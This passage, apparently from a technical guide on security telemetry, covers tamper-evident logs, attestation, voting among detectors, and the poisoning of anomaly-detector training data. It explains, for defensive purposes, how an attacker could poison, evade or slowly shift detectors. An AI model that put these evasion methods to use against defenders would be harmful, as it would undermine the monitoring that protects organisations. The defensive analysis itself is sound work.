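CUSTOS keeps its signing key in an enclave, a protected area of the processor that even the operating system can't read. The enclave adds each new record to a running hash. From time to time, another host sends a challenge containing a number it has never used before. The enclave must send back a signed reply containing that number and the records since the last check. Because the number is new each time, an attacker can't reuse an old reply. If no valid reply arrives within a time limit, the other host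 alerts the administrator, so each challenge also checks that the enclave is still responding.

An attacker might kill the logging program and restart it from an older saved state. To expose this, the enclave increases a hardware counter at every start and saves the counter's value at every orderly shutdown. After a forced kill, the saved value doesn't match the counter, so the enclave reports an error and the next check fails.

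Paccagnella and colleagues tested CUSTOS by replaying a recorded attack on one of 100 cloud machines, each of which challenged four others every ten seconds. The attacker got in through the Firefox browser, gained full control and erased the log. By then, other machines had copies of all but the last two seconds of the log. Those two seconds included the record of how the attacker gained full control. The next check exposed the erasure three seconds later. This single replay is good evidence for how quickly the checks work, but it doesn't test the enclave's protection because the cloud machines only simulated the enclave hardware. In a separate ten-minute run with the same settings, the longest any machine waited between checks was about 28 seconds.

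Some of the hosts doing the checking may also be compromised, and they could delete their copies. If each block of records goes to r randomly chosen hosts, out of N others of which f are compromised, the probability that all r are compromised is

(f/N) × ((f − 1)/(N − 1)) × … × ((f − r + 1)/(N − r + 1))

In the example company, 19 of the 999 other hosts that could check a compromised host are also compromised. The probability is 1.9 per cent with one copy and about 0.03 per cent with two. Paccagnella and colleagues also consider a network in which the attacker controls half of the machines. With 100 possible checkers and four copies, the probability is still only about 5.9 per cent. The attacker can improve these odds somewhat by delaying challenges from honest hosts and hoping that those from compromised hosts arrive in time.

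Schneier and Kelsey had suggested a simpler form of mutual checking, in which hosts regularly write each other's current chain values into their own logs. A compromised host would then have to match values that other machines had already stored in order to rewrite its history.

The enclave protects the key, but it gets its records from the operating system. After a takeover, the attacker can withhold real events or supply invented ones, and the enclave will sign whatever it receives. CUSTOS also assumes that the key doesn't leak through side effects such as patterns of memory access.

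### The cost of sealing

Schneier and Kelsey said in 1998, and again in the journal version, *Secure Audit Logs to Support Computer Forensics* (1999), that their method requires little computation. But a modern host can produce hundreds of thousands of system calls per second. CUSTOS processes a record in 0.92 microseconds, or about a million records a second. A logger that used a separate security chip took 20 milliseconds per record, or 50 records a second. CUSTOS slowed the tested applications by 1.3 to 6.4 per cent and increased the network traffic for logs by up to 2.7 per cent.

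A logger may also lose records at high load. Zhao and colleagues measured this loss for their own system, Nitro, and for three others. QuickLog2 is an earlier tamper-evident logger, eAudit is a fast logger without tamper protection, and eAudit-SEC is their version of eAudit with sealing added. The table gives results from three of their seven stress tests.

| Share of log data lost at full load | Mail server simulation | Web server test | Compiling the Linux kernel |
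|---|---|---|---|
| QuickLog2 | 93.9% | 95.2% | 30.9% |
| eAudit-SEC | 35.7% | 34.6% | 9.8% |
| eAudit | 1.9% | 0.9% | 0.0% |
| Nitro | 0.4% | 0.5% | 0.0% |

Nitro's highest loss in any of the seven tests was 2.2 per cent. It keeps a separate key and running tag for each processor core, so the cores don't wait for one another. It also shrinks the average record in the mail server test from 850 bytes to 24. Nitro runs on eBPF, which runs checked programs inside the Linux kernel, so administrators don't have to modify the kernel.

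A team choosing a logger should consider these losses as well as the cryptography. An attacker can create heavy load on purpose, and a record lost that way is as useful to the attacker as a deleted one. If the host numbers its records before any can be lost, the collector can at least count the missing ones.

Processing overhead also varied widely. QuickLog2 added between 15.9 and 895.1 per cent to the processor time of the tested programs. Zhao and colleagues report that Nitro performed 10 to 25 times better in stress tests and 2 to 10 times better in more ordinary use. They chose Nitro's settings from those that kept average overhead in the stress tests below 32 per cent. That figure can't be compared directly with those for CUSTOS, which come from other workloads and mostly measure response time. Each team also tested its own system.

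Nitro was tested against two tampering attacks, each run 20 times. It detected the alteration every time and correctly identified the records that were still genuine. For this test, however, it stored an encrypted tag for every record, which is more tags than it normally stores.

A variant called Nitro-R drops repeated records before sealing them. It removed 88 per cent of records in the stress tests and 50 per cent in the realistic ones. Zhao and colleagues recommend plain Nitro where log integrity matters most. Dropping repeats can also weaken anomaly detection. If a program reads the same file 1,000 times in a second, the reduced log may show only one read. A detector that counts events would have to train on reduced logs, and it could miss attacks that stand out only by their rate.

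### Checking what software the host has loaded

Sealing protects records, but the team also needs to know whether the software that produces them is genuine. Remote attestation lets a host prove to another machine which software it has loaded. It usually relies on a small security chip called a Trusted Platform Module (TPM). Before a program or driver runs, the system computes its hash and sends it to the chip. The chip hashes this together with the value already in one of its registers and stores the result there. Software can add to the register but can't set it to a chosen value, so the register summarises everything measured since the host started.

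A verifier checks the host by sending it a random number. The chip signs this number and the register's value, and the verifier compares that value with the one approved software would produce. On Linux, the integrity measurement architecture (IMA) extends this to individual files.

Attestation could expose one common type of EDR killer, because a flawed driver brought in by the attacker leaves its hash in the register. This works if the verifier has a list of the drivers the company uses, because a verifier that accepts any legitimate driver would accept the flawed one too. ESET warns that blocking all flawed drivers could disrupt older or business software.

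Updates are the main practical difficulty, because each one changes the hashes of the files it replaces, and a verifier without the new hashes will classify a healthy host as untrustworthy. *A practical approach for updating an integrity-enforced operating system* (2021) lists poor support for operating-system updates as one of the major obstacles to using these technologies in production. The system it proposes supports 99.76 per cent of the packages in Alpine Linux's main and community repositories, and makes the repositories 3.6 per cent larger.

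Attestation also describes software as it was when it loaded, so an attacker who takes over a running program by exploiting a memory flaw leaves its hash unchanged. In tests by Paccagnella and colleagues, a TPM took 734 milliseconds to produce one signed report, so a verifier can check a host every few minutes but not at every record. The register keeps a trace of anything loaded between checks until the host restarts, but the verifier may detect it only after the attack.

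### Comparing the host with what others observe

A team can also watch the host from somewhere the attacker doesn't control. Network equipment records connections, and the login service records who signs in, when and from which machine. If the host is a virtual machine, the hypervisor (the software that runs it) can inspect its memory and disk from outside.

These vantage points make it possible to detect false telemetry from a host. If the sensor on the accounts laptop reports 40 connections in an hour but the network equipment recorded 43, the three unreported connections are a reason to investigate. If the attacker replays telemetry from the day before, few of the reported connections will match today's traffic.

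Small mismatches can also come from unsynchronized clocks or records lost under load, so the team has to learn how large the mismatch usually is for each type of host. An attacker who stays within that margin will escape notice.

Monitoring from outside a host misses much of what happens on it. Network equipment can record that a laptop sent four gigabytes to an unfamiliar address, but usually not which program sent them or, if the traffic is encrypted, what they contained. It also doesn't record a word processor starting a command shell. An attacker who deletes only the host's record of that event and reports every connection truthfully will pass a comparison between the host's reports and the network's records. Laptops used at home may also bypass the company's network equipment. A hypervisor has access to more, but it must infer from raw memory what the programs are doing, and most companies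 don't run their laptops as virtual machines.

### Noticing silence

A missing heartbeat is weak evidence of an attack by itself. Suppose 150 of the 1,000 hosts are normally off at night and an attacker silences the sensors on five others. Raising an alarm for every silent host would produce 155 alarms that night, only five of them real. It would also produce about 150 on nights without an attack, so analysts would soon ignore the alarms.

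The alarm is far more useful if it goes off only when a silent host still produces network traffic. Suppose three of the 150 do so for innocent reasons, such as a crashed sensor or a computer that wakes up to install updates. If all five of the attacker's hosts are also active on the network, five of the eight alarms would be real, and the team could investigate all eight.

The check should include background traffic, such as requests to renew a network address. A laptop that is switched on usually produces some, whereas an encryption program can work on the laptop's own disk without contacting any other machine. If the attacker cuts the laptop off from the network completely, it will look switched off, and the team may not find out until its owner returns.

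A host that stops reporting can be suspicious even when there is no network traffic from it. One example is a database server that has run every night for a year and stops reporting at three in the morning. Another is 20 laptops in different departments that stop within the same minute, although a failed network switch could cause that if they share one. Defenders would catch both cases by tracking the hours when each type of host is expected to report and counting how many hosts stop together.

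The team must also decide how long a host can be silent before an alarm goes off. If hosts send a heartbeat every minute and the alarm goes off after three missed ones, an attacker has roughly three minutes. Ransomware attackers look for a short period without protection, so that may be enough time to do serious damage. A shorter limit would produce more false alarms from laptops with poor wireless connections. The collector should track missed heartbeats, because the attacker controls anything that runs on the compromised host.

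Software that stores telemetry should record a gap as missing data. If it fills the gap with zeros, the detector will receive a record of a host on which nothing happened, and may well give it a low anomaly score.

### Combining three vantage points

Once a team has several vantage points, it needs a rule for combining their alerts. Suppose it has three detectors, one each for the host sensor, the network and the login service, and that each detects 90 per cent of intrusions and raises a false alarm in 1 per cent of harmless cases, independently of the others.

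If a single alert is enough, the team misses an intrusion only when all three miss it, so the detection rate is 1 − 0.1³ = 99.9 per cent. The false-alarm rate is 1 − 0.99³, or about 3 per cent. If at least two must agree, the detection rate falls to 0.9³ + 3 × 0.9² × 0.1 = 97.2 per cent, and the false-alarm rate falls to about 0.03 per cent.

If the attacker silences the sensor on the host, the two remaining vantage points still detect 1 − 0.1² = 99 per cent of intrusions under "any one alerts", but only 0.9² = 81 per cent under "two must agree", because both must now alert.

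If an attacker makes one of three vantage points alert constantly, a rule that needs only one alert will raise a false alarm in every harmless case. A rule that needs two alerts will do so only when at least one of the two uncompromised vantage points also alerts wrongly. If each of those errs independently in 1 per cent of harmless cases, that happens about 2 per cent of the time (1 − 0.99²).

| Situation | Any one alerts | Two must agree |
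|---|---|---|
| All three honest: intrusions detected | 99.9% | 97.2% |
| All three honest: false alarms | 3.0% | 0.03% |
| One silenced: intrusions detected | 99% | 81% |
| One silenced: false alarms | 2.0% | 0.01% |
| One forging alerts: false alarms | 100% | 2.0% |

If the team judges each of 1,000 harmless hosts once a day, the "any one alerts" rule produces about 30 false alarms a day and the "two must agree" rule produces about one every three days. An attacker who forges alerts from the login service can flag every host at once, which would cause 1,000 false alarms a day under the first rule and about 20 under the second. Shared vantage points like the login service therefore need stronger protection than a sensor on one laptop, which normally affects only the verdict on that laptop.

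Most of the drop to 81 per cent comes from treating a silent sensor as if it had reported no attack. If the team knows that a sensor is silent, it can accept an alert from either of the other two for that host. This restores detection to 99 per cent and raises false alarms to 2 per cent, but only for hosts with silent sensors. An attacker who controls two of the three sensors could exploit this by silencing one and forging alerts from the other.

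More generally, suppose the attacker controls f of n vantage points and the rule requires k alerts. The attacker can't raise a false alarm alone if k is greater than f, and can't block a real one if at least k vantage points are honest and all of those judge correctly. Both conditions can hold only if n is at least 2f + 1, so three vantage points can tolerate one hostile one, and five can tolerate two. The "two must agree" rule takes the median of three yes-or-no votes, so one hostile vote can't change the result when the other two agree.

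### When the vantage points fail together

All these figures depend on the assumption that errors at the different vantage points are independent. In practice, the vantage points often miss the same attacks. For example, an intruder who signs in with a stolen password during office hours and uses ordinary administrative tools may look normal in the data from the sensor, the network and the login service.

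Suppose that 5 per cent of intrusions are of this kind and all three vantage points miss them, while each still detects 90 per cent of intrusions overall. The "any one alerts" rule then detects about 95 per cent, down from 99.9 per cent, so the team misses about 50 intrusions in 1,000 instead of one. Under the "two must agree" rule, detection falls from 97.2 to about 94 per cent.

False alarms can coincide too. A new backup program may look suspicious on the host, send unusual amounts of data and sign in to many machines. If such events account for half of each vantage point's false alarms and set off all three at once, the false-alarm rate of the "two must agree" rule rises from 0.03 per cent to about 0.5 per cent. If the three always agree, they perform no better than one, and either rule gives 90 per cent detection and 1 per cent false alarms.

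An attacker can also make all three vantage points fail together by compromising a collector they share or an administrator account that can change all their settings. Paccagnella and colleagues moved their checks from a central server to the hosts because the server was a single point of failure. A company that keeps a central collector can at least use separate accounts for each vantage point and store a copy of the records where none of those accounts can delete it.

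A team can test for shared blind spots by staging intrusions and counting how often two vantage points miss the same one. If each misses 10 of 100 intrusions and their misses are independent, both should miss about one, giving a combined detection rate of about 99 per cent. If both miss the same six, the combined rate is about 94 per cent. Some of the staged intrusions should use stolen passwords and ordinary tools, because a test using only noisy attacks would make the vantage points look more independent than they are.

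## Choosing a detector and cleaning its training data

Even accurate, properly sealed telemetry contaminates the training set if an intruder was already on some hosts when the team collected it. The damage depends heavily on the kind of detector the team chooses. The team can also try to remove the bad records before training, or limit how many of its models train on them.

### Eleven detectors on data from a water plant

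*Robustness of Anomaly Detection Models for Industrial Control Systems* (Ozbek, Ojo and colleagues, 2026) compares 11 anomaly detectors on SWaT, a dataset of readings from a water-treatment testbed during normal operation and during attacks. The prepared dataset had 449,919 records with 44 features each, and 12.14 per cent of them came from attacks.

The study contaminated the normal training data in three ways. Random injection adds attack records picked at random. Similarity-targeted injection adds the attack records closest to the mean of the normal data. Feature noise adds small random errors to some normal records, without adding any attacks. The study used each method at 1, 3, 5 and 10 per cent of the size of the clean training set and repeated every run with three random seeds, for a total of 396 contaminated runs and 33 clean ones.

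Their main measure is F1, which combines precision (the share of flagged records that really are attacks) with recall (the share of attack records that the detector flags):

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

A perfect detector has an F1 score of 1. In the table, the worst drop is the largest fall in F1 across the 12 combinations of method and budget, and the last column is the clean score minus that drop.

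| Detector | How it scores a record | Clean F1 | Worst drop | F1 left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM autoencoder | Error when a neural network compresses and rebuilds 30 consecutive records | 0.881 | 0.442 | 0.439 |
| LOF | Density of its surroundings compared with that of its 20 nearest neighbours | 0.876 | 0.660 | 0.216 |
| ABOD | Spread of the angles to 10 neighbours | 0.874 | 0.674 | 0.200 |
| Autoencoder | Error when a neural network compresses and rebuilds the record | 0.867 | 0.302 | 0.565 |
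| KNN | Distance to the fifth-nearest training record | 0.848 | 0.648 | 0.200 |
| One-class SVM | Position relative to a boundary around the normal data | 0.814 | 0.068 | 0.746 |
| PCA | Error after reducing the record to the main directions in which normal data vary | 0.813 | 0.045 | 0.768 |
| HBOS | Rarity of each value in a histogram of that feature | 0.771 | 0.007 | 0.764 |
| CBLOF | Distance to a cluster, allowing for the cluster's size | 0.754 | 0.182 | 0.572 |
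| Isolation forest | Number of random splits needed to separate it from other records | 0.733 | 0.000 | 0.733 |
| MCD | Distance from a centre computed without the most outlying records | 0.726 | 0.126 | 0.600 |

The ranking of detectors trained on clean data is almost useless for predicting their ranking when the training data is contaminated. In their worst runs, LOF, ABOD and KNN did no better than a program that flagged every record, which would get an F1 of about 0.22 on data with this share of attacks.

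The stable detectors missed more attacks on clean data than LOF did. The isolation forest missed 42 per cent of attack records and PCA missed 31 per cent, compared with 14 per cent for LOF. Contamination reduced the isolation forest's detection rate only slightly, partly because that rate was already lower.

Suppose a team is choosing between LOF and PCA and assumes that any contamination of its data will cause the worst drop. LOF then scores 0.063 higher than PCA on clean data but 0.552 lower on contaminated data, so PCA is the better choice if the chance of contamination exceeds about one in ten. Few companies can be 90 per cent sure that no attacker was inside their network while they collected a month of telemetry.

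### Why 1 per cent is enough

Random injection at the lowest budget caused most of the drop in F1. With 1 per cent of attack records added, F1 fell from 0.876 to about 0.398 for LOF, from 0.848 to 0.335 for KNN and from 0.874 to 0.305 for ABOD.

KNN scores a record by its distance to the fifth-nearest training record, so five similar attack records in the training set are enough to make a later attack look normal. The tens of thousands of normal records farther away don't affect that score. To save computing time, KNN, LOF and ABOD were trained on 50,000 records, of which about 500 were attacks at the 1 per cent budget. SWaT has 54,621 attack records, so a random 500 would include about nine from any attack that spans 1,000 records, which is more than the five that are enough to mislead KNN. LOF and ABOD use different formulas but have the same weakness.

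PCA finds the directions in which the whole dataset varies most, and these usually change very little if 1 per cent of the training records are attacks. HBOS counts values in wide bins, and a rare bin is still rare after gaining that 1 per cent. Each tree in the isolation forest is built from only 256 records, of which two or three would be attacks, and a few random splits still separate them from the rest.

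The LSTM autoencoder does not compare neighbours, but its F1 still fell to about 0.440 at 1 per cent contamination. A network trained on stretches of attack data learns to reconstruct them well, so its reconstruction error on later attacks shrinks and they become harder to detect. The plain autoencoder's F1 fell gradually to its lowest point, about 0.566, at 10 per cent contamination.

Similarity-targeted injection was often milder at low budgets because its records all come from near the centre of the normal data and so hide fewer kinds of attack. LOF, KNN and ABOD still failed as the budget rose. Feature noise had almost no effect, but the errors were random and small (a standard deviation of 0.15 times that of the feature). The test doesn't cover an attacker who controls a sensor, who could push its readings steadily in one direction.

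### How far to trust the ranking

SWaT is a single dataset from a plant that repeats the same processes. Laptops behave much less regularly, so a team would have to rerun the comparison on its own telemetry before relying on the table's ranking.

The benchmark probably exaggerates how badly the neighbour methods fail, because of how it divides its data. For every detector except the LSTM autoencoder, it assigns records to training and testing at random, so readings taken moments apart can end up in different sets. An attack record planted in the training data may then be nearly identical to one in the test data. This is realistic for an intrusion that continues after training, but a new kind of attack would have fewer planted records similar to it. The LSTM autoencoder's records stay in time order, but the attack records planted in its training data come from the whole attack period, including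 the part used to test it.

The detectors were also tuned unevenly. Ozbek and colleagues tried 426 configurations of the autoencoder and 216 of the LSTM autoencoder, and chose among the finalists partly by how well they withstood similarity-targeted injection. They left most of the other detectors at or near their default settings.

A more serious limitation is that nobody in this benchmark designed an attack against a particular detector. PCA resisted attack records picked without regard to how PCA works. An attacker who knows that a team uses it can send records that vary widely in the direction of the planned intrusion. If that direction becomes one of PCA's main components, PCA stops treating variation along it as an error. Ozbek and colleagues cite a 2009 study in which Rubinstein and colleagues distorted PCA detectors by deliberate poisoning. *Generic ML framework for fully unsupervised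 AD* (Ulmer and colleagues, 2024) also reports that models of this family, PCA included, "tend to perform rather poorly" on contaminated data. The SWaT result is good evidence about accidental contamination by an intruder who isn't thinking about the detector, but weak evidence about deliberate poisoning.

The benchmark sets each detector's threshold on clean, labelled data, including roughly 8,000 attack records. Most companies have no comparable data. A team that sets the threshold on the same contaminated telemetry could get worse results than the benchmark's, because attackers can poison thresholds too.

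### Filtering against records someone has checked

A team that can't check a month of telemetry may still be able to check a small part of it. *Detection of Adversarial Training Examples in Poisoning Attacks through Anomaly Detection* (Paudice, Muñoz-González and colleagues, 2018) describes how to use such a trusted set as a filter. For each class, the defender trains an outlier detector on the trusted records, sets a threshold at the score that 99 per cent of them fall below, and discards any new training record that scores higher.

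They tested the filter on simple classifiers, which separate two classes with a straight boundary, against attacks computed to cause as much error as possible. For a classifier that distinguished handwritten 1s from 7s, adding poisoned images equal to 20 per cent of the training set raised the error from 3.7 to 39.1 per cent, and the best filter reduced it to about 7 per cent. On a spam dataset, the same share of poison raised the error from 11.2 to 19.5 per cent, and filtering with most of the outlier detectors they tried brought it back to between 11 and 12 per cent.

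The filter worked because the attack's records were computed only to maximize damage, not to avoid detection, and such records lie far from genuine ones. An attacker who keeps the records close to normal does less damage with each one but gets more of them through.

The method may need a large trusted set, since the one in these experiments was as large as the training set (800 images each for the digits). A filter that keeps 99 per cent of genuine records also discards 1 per cent of them, or 10,000 a day for a company that collects a million a day. Most of these will be rare but harmless events, and a detector that never trains on them will later flag them. Paudice and colleagues also point out that if the attacker has records in the trusted set, the filter itself learns to let such records through.

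### Voting among slices of time

Without a trusted set, the team can compare parts of its data with one another. *Casting out Demons* (Cretu, Stavrou and colleagues, 2008) assumes that a particular attack appears only in short, scattered periods, while normal behaviour is continuous. If so, three hours of training data will probably not contain a given attack.

They worked with 500 hours of real network traffic from three web and mailing-list servers. The procedure has four steps:

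1. Divide the first 300 hours into slices of three hours and train a small anomaly detector on each, which gives 100 detectors.
2. Have all 100 judge every packet in the next 100 hours.
3. Discard a packet if the share of detectors that call it abnormal is greater than a voting threshold, V.
4. Train the final detector on the packets that remain.

They tested the result on the last 100 hours, using Anagram and Payl, two detectors that model the bytes inside packets. Anagram detected none of the attacks when it trained on the uncleaned traffic, because that traffic contained the same attacks. When it trained on the cleaned traffic, it detected all of them on all three servers. Payl's detection rate rose from 0 to 77 per cent on one server, from 40 to 61 on another and from 64 to 87 on the third.

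These gains are large, but the test traffic contained only 70 to 99 attack packets per server, which came from a few related attacks on forum software. Anagram's false-positive rate also rose on every server. On one, it rose from 0.01 to 0.34 per cent, which is about 2,200 false alarms among 656,000 packets, compared with 70 attack packets. Cretu and colleagues propose sending flagged packets to a heavily monitored copy of the server instead of to an analyst. This reduces the burden of false alarms but requires a copy of every service.

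Some of the added false alarms are inherent in the method, which cannot distinguish attacks from other rare events. A nightly backup appears in only one of every eight three-hour slices, so about 87 per cent of the slice detectors are trained without it and vote to discard it. Day-long slices would keep the nightly backup in the training data but still remove a monthly payroll run.

The vote removes an attack only if it is missing from enough slices. If a fraction p of the slice detectors trained on the attack, they classify it as normal and the remaining 1 − p classify it as abnormal. The vote removes the packet if 1 − p is greater than the threshold V. Cretu and colleagues got their best results with V between 0.15 and 0.45, so an attack would survive if it was present in at least 55 to 85 per cent of slices, depending on V.

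They tested this by placing one attack packet in every slice and in the data used for the final detector, with V at 0.35. Anagram's detection rate fell from 100 per cent to between 29 and 38 per cent. The false-positive rate stayed the same or fell slightly, so a team that monitored only false alarms would have missed the drop in detection.

In the example company, an attacker could start the harmless command shell from a word processor once a day for a month. If the team uses 30 daily slices and V is 0.35, the behaviour survives cleaning once it appears in 20 of them. That could take as few as 20 records if a slice detector can learn the behaviour from one record, as Anagram more or less can because it remembers the byte sequences it has seen. With three-hour slices, the attacker would have to be active in 156 of 240, including nights and weekends, when a laptop that starts a word processor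 is more likely to attract attention. Time slices therefore mainly force the attacker to persist, which intruders who stay for weeks can often do.

Cretu and colleagues also tried weighting each slice detector's vote by the number of packets it trained on, which worked slightly better in their tests. But an attacker can then gain votes by flooding the network during the slices that contain the attack. Giving every slice an equal vote prevents this.

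For long-lasting attacks, they propose comparing sites. Each site builds a model of the traffic it discarded and shares it with the others. If site A has learned to accept an attack that site B discarded, A can use B's model to find the attack in its own training data. To avoid this, the attacker would have to saturate every site at the same time. In the version they describe, a site removes a packet from its normal data if the packet matches even one other site's model. A hostile participant could therefore list ordinary traffic as abnormal and cause false alarms at every other site.

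### Voting among groups of hosts

A single company can make a similar comparison between its own hosts. If an intruder has been on 20 laptops for a month, the intruder's activity appears in every time slice of that month's data, but only in the data from those 20 laptops.

*Deep Partition Aggregation* (Levine and Feizi, 2020) turns this kind of comparison into a guarantee. The method divides the training set into k groups, trains a separate classifier on each, and assigns a new record to the class that gets the most votes. A poisoned record belongs to exactly one group, so it can change at most one vote. If the winning class leads by g votes, the attacker has to change about g/2 votes to overturn the result, because each changed vote reduces the lead by at most two.

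With 50 groups and a vote of 38 to 12 for "attack", corrupting any 12 groups could at most narrow the vote to 26 to 24, so the verdict would stand whatever the attacker put in them. Corrupting 13 could produce a 25 to 25 tie, and the outcome would then depend on the rule for ties. The proof needs no assumptions about how normal data look or how the classifier works, so it is much more general than the centroid bounds. The guarantee is largest when the vote is unanimous, at about k/2 corrupted groups.

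Levine and Feizi assign each record to a group separately. This would be useless for host telemetry, because a compromised laptop that sends 500 records a day would soon reach all 50 groups. The team should instead put all of a host's records in the same group. A compromised host can then corrupt at most one group, even if it sends ten times the usual volume, and the guarantee no longer depends on the attacker's share ν.

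A few details can break the separation between groups:

- A host must not be able to choose its own group. If the team assigns groups by a name that the attacker can edit, one laptop can appear under 50 names.
- The groups must not share anything computed from all the data. Levine and Feizi found that an earlier design they built on scaled its inputs using the entire training set, and they corrected this. A common alert threshold or a common neural network for extracting features would cause the same problem.
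- Training must give the same model every time it runs on the same data, so they sort the records and fix the random seed. Otherwise nobody can say how an untouched group would have voted.

A group also counts as corrupted if the attacker has only sent requests to a web server in it.

The guarantee covers only the effect of poisoning. If most of the 50 models would have missed an intrusion even with clean training data, the vote will be wrong too.

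### Twenty hosts in 17 groups

If the company randomly assigns its 1,000 hosts to 50 groups of 20, each group has about a 66.5 per cent chance of containing none of the 20 compromised hosts. The attacker therefore corrupts about 17 groups on average (50 × 0.335), and the result of a 38 to 12 vote is no longer guaranteed to hold. The vote would have to be at least 43 to 7 to withstand 17 corrupted groups.

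The team could use more groups. Twenty compromised hosts can corrupt at most 20 groups, so a smaller majority is safe when there are many groups.

| Groups | Hosts in each | Votes needed to withstand any 20 compromised hosts |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 20 | 46 (92%) |
| 100 | 10 | 71 (71%) |
| 200 | 5 | 121 (60.5%) |

But each model then learns from fewer hosts. Levine and Feizi measured the effect of this on images of handwritten digits (MNIST), everyday objects (CIFAR-10) and traffic signs (GTSRB). The last column of the next table shows how many inserted or deleted training images the method can withstand for at least half of the test images.

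| Dataset | Groups | Accuracy of one model | Accuracy of the vote | Guaranteed changes withstood |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1,200 | 77.0% | 95.9% | 448 |
| MNIST | 3,000 | 49.5% | 93.4% | 509 |
| CIFAR-10 | 50 | 56.4% | 70.2% | 9 |
| CIFAR-10 | 250 | 35.2% | 55.7% | 5 |
| CIFAR-10 | 1,000 | 23.2% | 44.5% | None |
| GTSRB | 50 | 73.9% | 89.2% | 20 |
| GTSRB | 100 | 35.6% | 55.9% | 4 |

On the easy digit dataset, using more groups did little harm and improved the guarantee. On the other two datasets, the models became so inaccurate that they often disagreed, which narrowed the voting margins and weakened the guarantee. The guarantee for CIFAR-10 offers little protection, since it covers only nine poisoned images out of 50,000.

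The team can't use these figures to predict how much accuracy it would lose on host telemetry. Each group of 20 hosts sends about 20,000 records a day, far more than the 1,000 images per group in the first CIFAR-10 row. But records from one host resemble one another, so those 20,000 may vary less than 20,000 unrelated records would. The team also has to run 50 models on every new record.

Poisoning may cause some loss that no defence can prevent. *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) argues that partition voting, used with the most data-efficient learner available, comes within a constant factor of the best protection any defence can give. The argument depends on an unproved conjecture, and the constant could make a large difference in practice.

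A better way to preserve the guarantee may be to choose the groups by how intrusions spread. Attackers often move between machines that share an administrator, a login server or a local network. A company whose offices have separate administrators can make each office one group or a few groups. An intruder who compromises 20 laptops in one office might then corrupt only three groups out of 50, and a vote of 29 to 21 would be safe. The protection disappears if the attacker obtains an account that works in every office.

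Grouping hosts by department would work badly, because a model trained only on the accounts department will flag a programmer's tools as abnormal. If engineering makes up only a few of the 50 groups, the other departments' models will outvote engineering's and flag its ordinary work. Each group should contain hosts that are likely to be compromised together, but all the groups should have a similar mix of jobs. A company may not have many such groups.

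### Poisoned labels

A classifier trained on both normal and attack records also depends on its labels. These come from analysts who close alerts, antivirus products and shared databases, and an attacker may be able to influence any of these sources. For instance, an attacker could set off hundreds of harmless alerts that resemble a planned intrusion until tired analysts mark the whole pattern as benign.

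Because attacks are rare, a small number of false labels can corrupt a large share of the attack labels. Of the example company's million records a day, 200 are attack records. Relabelling 100 of them as normal changes 0.01 per cent of all labels but half of the attack labels. A team should therefore calculate the attacker's share separately for each class.

Wulnye, Agyemang and colleagues (2026), in *Robustness Analysis of Machine Learning Models for IoT Intrusion Detection*, tested four kinds of poisoning on three datasets of traffic from internet-connected devices: label flipping, inserted extreme values, artificial outliers, and attack records altered to resemble normal traffic. They trained a logistic regression model (which draws one straight boundary), a deep neural network, and two classifiers that each combine many decision trees (random forest and gradient boosting).

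Label flipping did the most harm, reducing accuracy by up to 40 per cent. Logistic regression and the neural network were affected most, and the two tree methods were steadier. Altered attack records did harm mainly on one dataset, CICIoT2023, where logistic regression and the neural network again did worst. Artificial outliers had milder effects.

The ranking is plausible, since many trees can outvote a few trained on false labels. But a random forest has no guarantee like Levine and Feizi's, because one poisoned record can be in the training samples of many trees. Wulnye and colleagues also don't state what share of the labels they flipped, so a defender can't tell whether the 40 per cent came from a realistic attack or an enormous one. Accuracy is also a poor measure here. Their random forest had 99.3 per cent accuracy on clean CICIoT2023 data but an F1 of only 74.2 per cent.

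They rate label flipping as fairly easy to detect if someone checks the labels carefully, while Paudice and colleagues found it hard to detect with a filter. Both can be right, because a flipped record is a genuine record with the wrong label and may not look like an outlier. On the spam dataset, with 20 per cent of labels flipped at random, their filter reduced the error only from 18.0 to 14.9 per cent. Having a second analyst relabel a random sample is slower but works even when the flipped records look normal. The sample should draw heavily on alerts that analysts closed as harmless, since false labels there hide attacks.

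Levine and Feizi strengthen partition voting against attacks that change only labels. Each model can learn from all the records but uses only the labels in its own group. On CIFAR-10 with 1,000 groups, the vote was 89.0 per cent accurate and withstood 392 flipped labels for at least half of the test images. The general method with the same number of groups was 44.5 per cent accurate and could not guarantee this for half of the images. The label-only version would suit a company that trusts its telemetry but not its labels. It assumes that the records themselves are sound, which is false if compromised hosts write some of them.

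Bad labels can also come from a shared source, as happened at VirusTotal, a service that scans uploaded files with many antivirus products. MITRE ATLAS, a public catalogue of attacks on AI systems, includes the case, and AVID (2023), a database of AI vulnerabilities, reproduces it. Researchers at the security company McAfee noticed an unusual rise in reports of one ransomware family and found that many samples had reached the platform within a short period, all with the same compile time. According to *VirusTotal Poisoning*, an early record of the incident, the samples' text strings were identical and their code was between 74 and 98 per cent the same. Someone had used a tool that rewrites a program's code to turn one file into many variants. Some of the variants did not run but still received the family's label.

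The incident is evidence that an outsider can fill a shared source with misleading samples, but not of how much training on them harmed any detector. If a family has 100 genuine samples and someone uploads 900 variants of one file, a classifier could learn what the family looks like mostly from that file. A team that uses such a source can group nearly identical files and give each group the weight of a single sample, much as it gives each host the same total weight. It can also run the files in an isolated environment and leave out those that do nothing.

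## Retraining on live data without following the attacker

A team that retrains every week needs to clean its training data each time. A common precaution is to leave out any record that the current detector flags. This removes obvious attacks, but it also makes each week's training data depend on the previous week's detector.

Gradual poisoning exploits retraining on live data. At first, the compromised hosts send records that are slightly unusual but that the detector still accepts. The next version of the detector learns from these records and accepts slightly more unusual ones, which the hosts then send. After enough rounds, the detector accepts an intrusion it would have flagged at the start, although no single batch looked alarming. Researchers call this a "boiling frog" attack, after the folk tale about a frog that stays in slowly heating water.

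The formulas for the centroid detector put an upper bound on how far an attacker can shift it through retraining, but they don't cover most other detectors. The evidence for those detectors comes from experiments.

### Turning a PCA detector with fluctuating traffic

In *Antidote* (2009), Rubinstein, Nelson and colleagues attacked a PCA detector that Lakhina, Crovella and Diot had published in 2004. The detector monitors a backbone network, the long-distance links between an internet provider's sites, for surges such as denial-of-service attacks, which flood a target with traffic. The data came from Abilene, a US backbone with 12 sites. Each record covers five minutes of traffic on 54 links, so a week produces 2,016 records.

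Traffic on these links tends to rise and fall together, so PCA can describe most of the variation with only four directions, which span the normal subspace. The detector splits each record into a part inside this subspace and a residual outside it, and uses the squared length of the residual as the anomaly score.

Suppose an attack adds δ units of traffic in a direction at an angle φ to the subspace. Leaving aside the residual of the ordinary traffic, the score is

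(δ sin φ)²

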